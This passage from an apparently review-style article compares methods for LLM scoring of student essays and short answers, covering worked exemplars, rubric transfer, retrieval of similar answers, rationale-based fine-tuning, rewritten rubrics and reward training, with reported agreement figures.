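| Ashok Kumar and colleagues | No | Yes, under other rubrics | 47.0% | 0.412 |
| Ashok Kumar and colleagues | No | No | 39.9% | 0.346 |

A new rubric lowered alpha by about 0.17, and adding new essays lowered it by roughly another 0.07. In the later study, GPT-5 reached 0.476 when given only the rubric text, with no training on any of the rubrics. It did better than a small model trained on similar criteria.

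The rubric's text did the most to limit the loss. When Ashok Kumar and colleagues gave Llama only the new rubric's name and a one-line definition, alpha was close to zero. With the description of each level, but no justifications, alpha was 0.318. Justifications raised it to 0.346 and accuracy from 36.2% to 39.9%.

That last gain did not hold for familiar rubrics, where Peczuh and colleagues found that justifications lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 57.3%. Perhaps a model trained on a rubric can go straight from the essay to the score, while a model given a new rubric benefits from connecting the essay to the rubric's wording. If so, reasoning helps most with transfer, and studies that test only new answers to old questions would underestimate its benefit. But the evidence is indirect, because the model was trained on thousands of examples rather than prompted with a few exemplars, and the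 justifications came from a model that already knew the score.

Ashok Kumar and colleagues also trained Llama to label six general features of an essay before scoring it, such as how explicit the main claim is and whether the evidence supports it. When both the rubric and the essays were new, this raised macro-F1 from 0.353 to 0.403 and alpha from 0.346 to 0.363. Asking the model to write an observation about each feature as well lowered alpha to 0.195, and the scores were worse than when it labeled no features.

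All of these alphas need some caution, because each one pools scores from six rubrics with very different distributions. Most essays cite no sources, so 287 of the 500 received the lowest level for the use of sources, while the most common level for avoiding fallacies was the second highest. Based on the published counts, a marker who read none of the essays and always gave the most common level for each rubric would be right 52.7% of the time and have a pooled QWK of about 0.47. This marker's accuracy would be higher than Llama's on any unseen rubric in the table and about equal to GPT-5's.

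The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the most common level for a rubric that hasn't been used yet. Still, a pooled agreement of 0.4 doesn't prove that a model can tell a strong essay from a weak one. Results for single rubrics are more informative. Peczuh and colleagues' best version of Llama had a pooled alpha of 0.606 on familiar rubrics, but its alphas for single rubrics ranged from 0.74 for the use of sources to 0.23 for the evaluation of evidence, where it gave every essay the same level.

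### Procedures that stop working outside the examples

Experiments outside scoring suggest that reasoning can work on one set of cases and fail on the next because a model can reproduce the form of a procedure without applying it as widely as a person would. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a model lists the moves needed to rearrange a set of blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The examples explained how to build stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20 blocks.

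The explained examples raised GPT-4's success rate on 261 of these problems from 3.8% to 59.3%. However, accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew, even though the procedure is the same for four blocks as for 20. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the examples helped only when they were very specific to the problem. Their figures support this less well, because GPT-4 still reached 51.3% with examples of a more general method, which takes apart any existing stacks and then rebuilds. Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with the general method and 24.5% with the specific one.

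Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo solved all 118 possible single-step sums in an arithmetic task but could not reliably work through long chains of them, so errors in individual steps do not explain the failure. When it had to join the last letters of a long list of words, it tended to give the right letters in the wrong order or number. Counting coin flips was an exception, as accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 30 flips even though the examples had far fewer.

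Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained their own models from scratch so that they would know exactly what the training data contained. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They trained on puzzles that required two operations in a row on a string of letters. One kind of operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns ABCD into NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns ABCD into BCDA. The model wrote the intermediate string before its answer.

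A model was right every time on combinations from its training. A model trained on every combination except two moves in a row solved only 0.01% of those, although its training had included the move in other combinations. Its intermediate string was always correct. In training, an alphabet shift had always followed a first move, and the model seems to have applied the shift here too.

In another test, the model had practised the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the reverse order. It always wrote the wrong intermediate string, but its final answer was always right because the order doesn't affect the result. Anyone who checked only the answers would have thought the model had followed the instructions.

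Both studies are open to good objections. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are old, and current models solve much harder problems than a stack of 20 blocks. But a model's ability to plan without examples doesn't show that it learns procedures from them. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained only on letter puzzles, while a large model's training data includes a great deal of marking, argument and explanation. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the puzzles. That only partly answers the objection, since intensive training on one kind of puzzle may itself narrow a model's behaviour, and exemplars in a prompt don't change its weights.

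For scoring, the failures on long problems matter least, because an answer about the iced glass takes only two or three steps. Length matters when a rubric has many points, and GPT-4 sometimes added up its subscores wrongly on the one with nine. Large models also seem able to combine familiar steps in new ways. In Cohn and colleagues' later study, GPT-4o scored partly correct answers well even though neither of its two exemplars showed a partly correct answer, but it hardly needed exemplars at all.

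The question of scope applies more directly to scoring. In Blocksworld, a program can check whether a plan builds the stack. A rubric is vaguer, so a model that applies an exemplar's reason too widely still produces a plausible score, as GPT-4 did after the researchers' correction about absorption. A more capable model would not necessarily avoid this, because the raters decided where each convention applies. But when Zhao and colleagues made the missing combinations about 0.015% of a model's training data, it quickly learned to solve them. Similarly, one or two scored answers to a new question might help more than many answers to an old one.

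### More exemplars, and exemplars chosen for each answer

Adding exemplars helps some models much more than others. With GPT-5 on the critical-thinking essays, Peczuh and colleagues found that examples scored under the same rubric raised alpha from 0.487 to 0.542 but left accuracy about the same. One, three and five examples gave nearly the same results. Wei, Beckman and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, with up to five random examples per label for each question, and report accuracy gains of 5 to 15%. *The Veln(ia)s is in the Details* (2025) tested models on short answers in Latvian and Lithuanian. The largest models did equally well with and without examples, two small ones improved, and Mistral 7B got worse.

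A rubric that names the required concepts can improve scoring more than extra exemplars. On two sets of statistics questions, Wei, Beckman and colleagues' model did about 8 to 10% better with such a rubric than with many examples. On a third dataset, the rubric was no better than two examples. That rubric gave full marks to an answer that "fulfills all the requirements of the task", without specifying those requirements.

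A program can choose exemplars separately for each new answer by searching a pool of scored answers for the ones closest in meaning and putting those in the prompt. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of a bioinformatics course, explains why similar examples are useful even without a search: most new answers resemble one of the graded examples, which give the model a "blueprint" for the response. The models graded too generously with examples alone, too strictly with a rubric alone, and best with both. The rubric was essential on the harder questions.

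Retrieval can raise agreement even if the model learns nothing about the criteria, because similar answers to a question usually have the same score and the model can copy it. Let p be the share of new answers whose closest example has the right score, a the model's accuracy when it judges for itself, and c the share of answers for which it copies. If copying is equally likely for easy and hard answers,

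$$\text{accuracy} = c\,p + (1-c)\,a$$

If the model's own judgement is right 70% of the time (a = 0.70), a copied score is right 85% of the time (p = 0.85), and the model copies 60% of the time, its accuracy is 0.51 + 0.28 = 0.79. That is nine points higher than without retrieval, though the model's own judgement hasn't improved. On a new question that nobody has scored, the closest examples come from other questions, and p might fall to 0.40. Accuracy would then be 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52, which is 18 points lower than with no examples.

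Models sometimes copy from their exemplars, as some of Dinh and colleagues' judges did. A researcher could measure how much of a gain comes from copying by also testing a program that only copies the score of the closest exemplar. If the model with retrieval only matches that program, it has probably learned nothing about the rubric from the exemplars. The researcher could also remove every answer to the test question from the exemplar pool and measure how much of the gain remains.

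Copying fails most often near the boundary between two scores. "The vapour in the air cooled and turned to water" and "The vapour in the glass cooled and turned to water" are almost identical, but only the first correctly identifies where the water came from. Chu and colleagues likewise criticise similarity searches for often failing to separate correct reasoning from a plausible misconception in similar words. GUIDE uses pairs of similar answers with different scores. A new answer that resembles one member of a pair also resembles the other, so copying is less reliable and the difference between them is more useful for scoring. For a new question, however, someone would first have to score some answers by hand to supply the pairs.

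## Other uses of raters' reasoning: rewritten rubrics and fine-tuning

Scored answers can also help a model without appearing in its prompt. A researcher can work out the reasons behind the scores and write them into the rubric, or fine-tune a smaller model on the answers, scores and reasons together. Some of these methods use only the reasons or only the examples, so they can help show which of the two makes exemplars effective.

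### Reasoning reconstructed from scores

Most collections of human scores contain no reasons, because writing them down takes raters far longer than giving a number. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, reconstruct the missing reasons with a reasoning model, which writes out a "thinking trace" before it answers. For a short story that raters scored 2 out of 5 for complexity, the procedure is as follows:

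1. The model reads the story and the raters' codebook, which contains their instructions and rating scale, but not their score. It writes 16 separate traces, each ending in a rating.
2. A program discards every trace that does not end in a 2 and keeps the first one that does. If none does, the story drops out.
3. The researchers use the surviving traces either to fine-tune a small model, which learns to write a trace and then a rating, or to rewrite the codebook.

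They tried this on eight rating tasks. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the model and the raters rank the items in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The table gives tau for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Task | Before training | Trained on traces | Trained on ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, complexity | 0.177 | 0.463 | 0.329 |
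| Stories, engagement | 0.275 | 0.048 | 0.166 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.322 | 0.283 |
| News summaries, consistency | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.193 |
| News summaries, fluency | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.167 |
| Translations | 0.171 | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Chatbot responses, correctness | 0.162 | 0.297 | 0.103 |
| Chatbot responses, helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.072 |
| Mean | 0.197 | 0.281 | 0.191 |

Training on ratings alone left the mean about where it started. This suggests that the traces account for the whole gain, though the comparison removes reasoning from the scoring as well as from the training data. The small model was built to reason before it answers, and the version trained on ratings stopped doing so. The small model may also have gained by imitating a better model rather than the raters. Training it on the first trace for each item, regardless of the rating that trace reached, would show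 how much the human scores contributed.

On story engagement, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of good training data, although the same collection of stories produced the largest gain on complexity. The average squared error on engagement fell from 1.939 to 1.364, so the ratings moved closer to the raters' while the ranking got worse. The model may have learned how harshly the raters scored without learning which stories they found engaging. Complexity is visible in the text, for example in the number of characters and plot lines, whereas engagement is a reader's reaction, and a model may be unable to reconstruct the reasons for it. Another small model, based on Llama, hardly changed on engagement but did not improve on complexity either.

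### The right score for other reasons

A trace that reaches the rater's score may not follow the rater's reasoning. With five possible ratings and 16 attempts, the filter is easy to pass. A model that picked ratings at random would match the rater at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^{16} \approx 0.97$$

A real model does better than chance, but the filter still lets through a good deal. Suppose a share q of its traces rest on the rater's grounds and reach the right score with probability a, while the rest reach it with probability b. Among the traces that survive, the share resting on the rater's grounds is

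$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If q is 0.3, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, this comes to 0.24 / 0.45, or 53%. That is up from 30% before filtering, but the model would still learn something else from nearly half of the training data. If a and b are equal, the filter doesn't change the mixture. That would happen in the invented class where every full-mark answer about the iced glass contained the word "condensed", because a trace based only on the keyword would always pass.

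Some evidence suggests that a is usually larger than b. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares the rationales of LLM judges with human ones in several languages, found that the judges' rationales covered less of the human reasoning when their verdicts were wrong. Hua and colleagues saw no such pattern in their thirty essays when scores differed by a point.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a matching trace is only more likely to resemble the rater's thinking. They leave its validity untested and ask whether it can be a useful proxy. That is reasonable if the goal is only to bring scores closer to the raters', and the results on seven of the eight tasks support it. But their evidence is agreement on scores, which does not justify their later description of the traces as "high-fidelity proxies" for human reasoning. They also suggest showing raters several traces and asking which comes closest to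 their own reasoning. This would provide evidence from the raters themselves, although people cannot always tell what led them to a judgement.

### Rules written from the traces

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite a codebook. The model summarised ten traces per rating level into step-by-step instructions, then extracted short criticisms from 50 traces per level. A program grouped similar criticisms, and the model used the most typical ones to describe each level. In the original complexity scale, a 2 meant a "somewhat simple" story with few elaborate elements. The new description adds that these elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

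Four strong models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, rated the same items with the old and new codebooks. Mean tau rose from 0.316 with the old codebook to 0.361 with the new one, and all eight tasks improved. Even engagement rose, from 0.303 to 0.380. These prompts contained no scored examples, so written rules can provide some of the benefit without them. Like the guidelines in *CoTAL*, a rule can also state how far a convention extends. Even with the old codebook, the strong models did better than the small model trained on traces, so anyone who can use a strong model has little reason to fine-tune a small one this way.

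The new codebooks also made the four models agree more with each other, but that doesn't by itself show that they agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that when a model clarified rubrics without seeing human scores, LLM judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. This suggests that the human scores in the filter mattered, though a codebook written from unfiltered traces would be a more direct test.

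A person can read a codebook and correct it. The complete example codebook that Zhang and colleagues publish describes five levels of complexity, but then tells the rater to "Rate solely based on the Engagement criterion". An editor could delete that line in seconds. If a fine-tuned model had learned the same error, someone would have to infer it from odd scores.

Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, instead use the model's scoring mistakes to rewrite the rubric. The model scores ten essays and explains each score. It then receives the human scores and proposes a new rubric, which replaces the old one only if it raises QWK on 100 other essays. After ten rounds, the researchers test the best rubric on new essays. The table gives QWK for American school essays from the public ASAP dataset and for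 TOEFL essays.

| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL, before | TOEFL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One line | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The best rubric on each dataset began as a single line asking for a score from 1 to 6 based on content. The process revised it using raters' scores and the model's own explanations, without any rater's reasons. Wu and colleagues had found that graded answers made Mixtral's rubrics worse, but their procedure did not test each rubric on other answers before accepting it. Only two of the five models that Harada and colleagues tried improved on TOEFL, so the process is not reliable for every model. The new rubrics also contain rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". These rules can raise QWK by correcting a model's severity, but they may also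 reward surface cues, because the process selects rubrics by scores alone.

### Evidence before the score

A rubric can shape the model's reasoning without any scored answers. *AutoSCORE*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Ding and colleagues, splits the scoring into two prompts. In the first, the model fills in a form with the evidence for each component of the rubric. In the second, it receives the form, the rubric and the pupil's answer, and gives a score. One question was about which plastic stretched most in an experiment and how to improve the method. Full marks required a valid conclusion and two improvements, so the form had a true-or-false entry for the conclusion and lists for the improvements. The researchers designed a form by hand for each question.

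The table compares this with a single prompt that asked for a score directly. The figures are QWK.

| Task | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, AutoSCORE | Llama 3.1 70B, one prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, AutoSCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.701 | 0.717 | 0.533 | 0.504 |
| Biology answers | 0.681 | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.660 |
| English answers | 0.540 | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.490 |
| Essays | 0.251 | 0.344 | 0.428 | 0.575 |

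The gains were most consistent on the English answers and essays, whose rubrics have the most components. The biology rubric mainly requires counting, and there the extra step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. The paper's text reports a 26.9% rise in GPT-4o's accuracy on essays, but the results table shows a fall from 0.280 to 0.269.

Because the single prompt had neither exemplars nor a request for reasoning, the gain could come from the form or from having the model reason before it scores. CoT exemplars with the usual template of evidence, criterion and score might work equally well.

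The forms are easier to check than free prose. Wang and colleagues had two people identify the evidence in a fifth of the science and biology answers. The model agreed with them in 90% of cases on whether a science answer had a valid conclusion, and in 72% on the number of improvements to the design. In the paper's example, the pupil suggests stating the kind of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The form lists only the weight, and the answer gets 2 points instead of 3. Raters might also give no credit for naming the plastic, but a teacher can see from the form what the model left out. Correcting the form would not necessarily correct the score, since the second prompt also contains the pupil's answer and the model can score from that.

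### Rationales as training data

In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B the human scores for nearly 13,000 school essays and had it write a one-sentence justification for each score. They then trained a model with under a billion weights to produce a score followed by its justification. Its average QWK was 0.711, compared with 0.664 after the same training without justifications. The advantage over good conventional training is small, because an established scorer trained on scores alone had already reached 0.700.

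When Do and colleagues trained the model to write the justification first, QWK was only 0.682. The better version writes the score first, so the justification cannot have influenced the score. Learning to write justifications must have helped during training, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to relevant features of the essays.

The justifications may not even need to make sense. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) shuffled the words of the rationales used to train small question-answering models. GPT-2's result on one dataset fell only from 70.9 to 69.6 when the rationale came after the answer, but from 67.2 to 34.6 when it came before. If the same is true of essay scoring, shuffled rationales would produce much of the gain that Do and colleagues found.

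Training on coherent reasons may still protect a model from surface cues. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested fine-tuned models on cases where a misleading cue pointed to the wrong answer. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a model fine-tuned on shuffled rationales was less robust than one fine-tuned on intact rationales in all but one test. A scorer trained on shuffled rationales could therefore become easier to mislead even if it lost little accuracy on ordinary essays.

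It is also unclear whether the writer of a rationale should see the score. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that giving a model the correct label produced much better explanations, because the model could concentrate on explaining it. On problems with checkable answers, though, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning written with the answer in view made worse training data than reasoning written without it. Most of the harm came from chains that stated the answer early. Zhang and colleagues hid the score when they sampled their traces. They also tried explanations written with the score in view, after removing any mention of the score and keeping only the explanations from which another model could recover it. Codebooks based on these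 explanations did worse on story engagement (a tau of 0.330 instead of 0.380) but about as well on the two other tasks they tried.

Reasons seem to help more when there are few scored essays. In *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 760 of 951 essays by Chinese primary-school pupils for training. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on scores alone gave a QWK of 0.432 for the overall score. Adding an analysis before the scores raised it to 0.528. Gemini 3 wrote these analyses with access to the human scores. But a much smaller conventional network reached 0.519 without any analysis, and the test set had only about 95 essays, all with exact agreement between the two raters.

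### Rewards for scores and feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, used it to train a 9-billion-parameter model that writes feedback on an essay and then scores it. One reward depends on how close the score is to the human score. The other is the share of yes-or-no checks that the feedback passes, according to an LLM judge. The 166 checks, spread across eight essay questions, cover matters such as whether the feedback addresses the main criteria and whether its claims match the essay. The researchers developed them from 50 samples of teachers' feedback that models and experts had revised. Teachers' reasoning therefore enters training through the checks, and the training data contains no reference feedback.

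Training with the score reward alone produced almost the same average QWK as training with both rewards (0.802 and 0.803), but the feedback became much worse. It passed 45% of the checks, compared with 62% before training and 68% with both rewards. Two engineers who compared feedback on 240 essays preferred the version trained with both rewards 96% of the time. Teachers might have judged differently, but a preference this strong is hard to dismiss.

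On one question, the feedback improved early in training and then got worse, while the scores stayed accurate. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first used its feedback to decide the score, then learned to score directly from the essay. If so, the second reward may have improved the feedback without making the score depend on it again. The checks for "faithfulness" test whether the feedback is true to the essay, not whether it determined the score.

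Fine-tuning the same model on scores alone gave 0.784. In an earlier study, GPT-4 reached only 0.474 with a few scored examples in its prompt. The advantage over prompting therefore seems to come mostly from training on thousands of scored essays, and at most 0.02 of it from the rewards. GPT-4 is an old model, but the newer Qwen3.7-Max reached only 0.446 without examples. That rose to 0.506 when the prompt asked why the essay did not deserve the next lower score. The model had been giving scores that were too low, and the question directed it to the essay's strengths.

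### Choosing between these methods and exemplars

None of these studies tested its method against CoT exemplars using the same model and the same answers. Leelawat and Griffin came close when they compared graded examples with a rubric, but they did not vary the reasoning. Peczuh and colleagues found that a Llama model fine-tuned with justifications agreed with raters slightly better than GPT-5 did with scored examples in its prompt, but the model differed as well as the method.

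The table sets out the practical differences.

| Method | Scored cases | Main cost | What a person can inspect and correct | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT exemplars | From 2 to about 12 in the prompt, and more to check it | Raters' discussions and writing for each question | Every exemplar, though a correction can have side effects | Mostly new answers to the same question |
| Rewritten rubric | 200 for Harada and colleagues | Many model calls at the start, then an ordinary prompt | The whole rubric | New answers, and for Zhang and colleagues' codebooks, other models |
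| AutoSCORE | None, except to check it | A form for each question and two model calls per answer | The evidence for each score | Gains on several tasks, each with its own form |
| Fine-tuning on rationales | About 760 for Yang and colleagues, thousands for Do and colleagues | Generating the rationales and training the model | The training data, but not what the model learned from it | Mostly new answers, with one small gain on new rubrics |
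| Rubric rewards | Thousands | 156 hours of training on eight processors, plus the checks | The checks and the feedback, but not the basis of the score | New essays on the same eight questions |

Ashok Kumar and colleagues found the gain on new rubrics when they trained Llama with justifications. Rewritten rubrics may need fewer cases than the table suggests. On story engagement, Zhang and colleagues got most of their improvement from about a hundred traces, each from a different scored story. A teacher with a class of 25 has only a quarter as many answers to mark, so the realistic options for a single class are a few exemplars or a form like AutoSCORE's.
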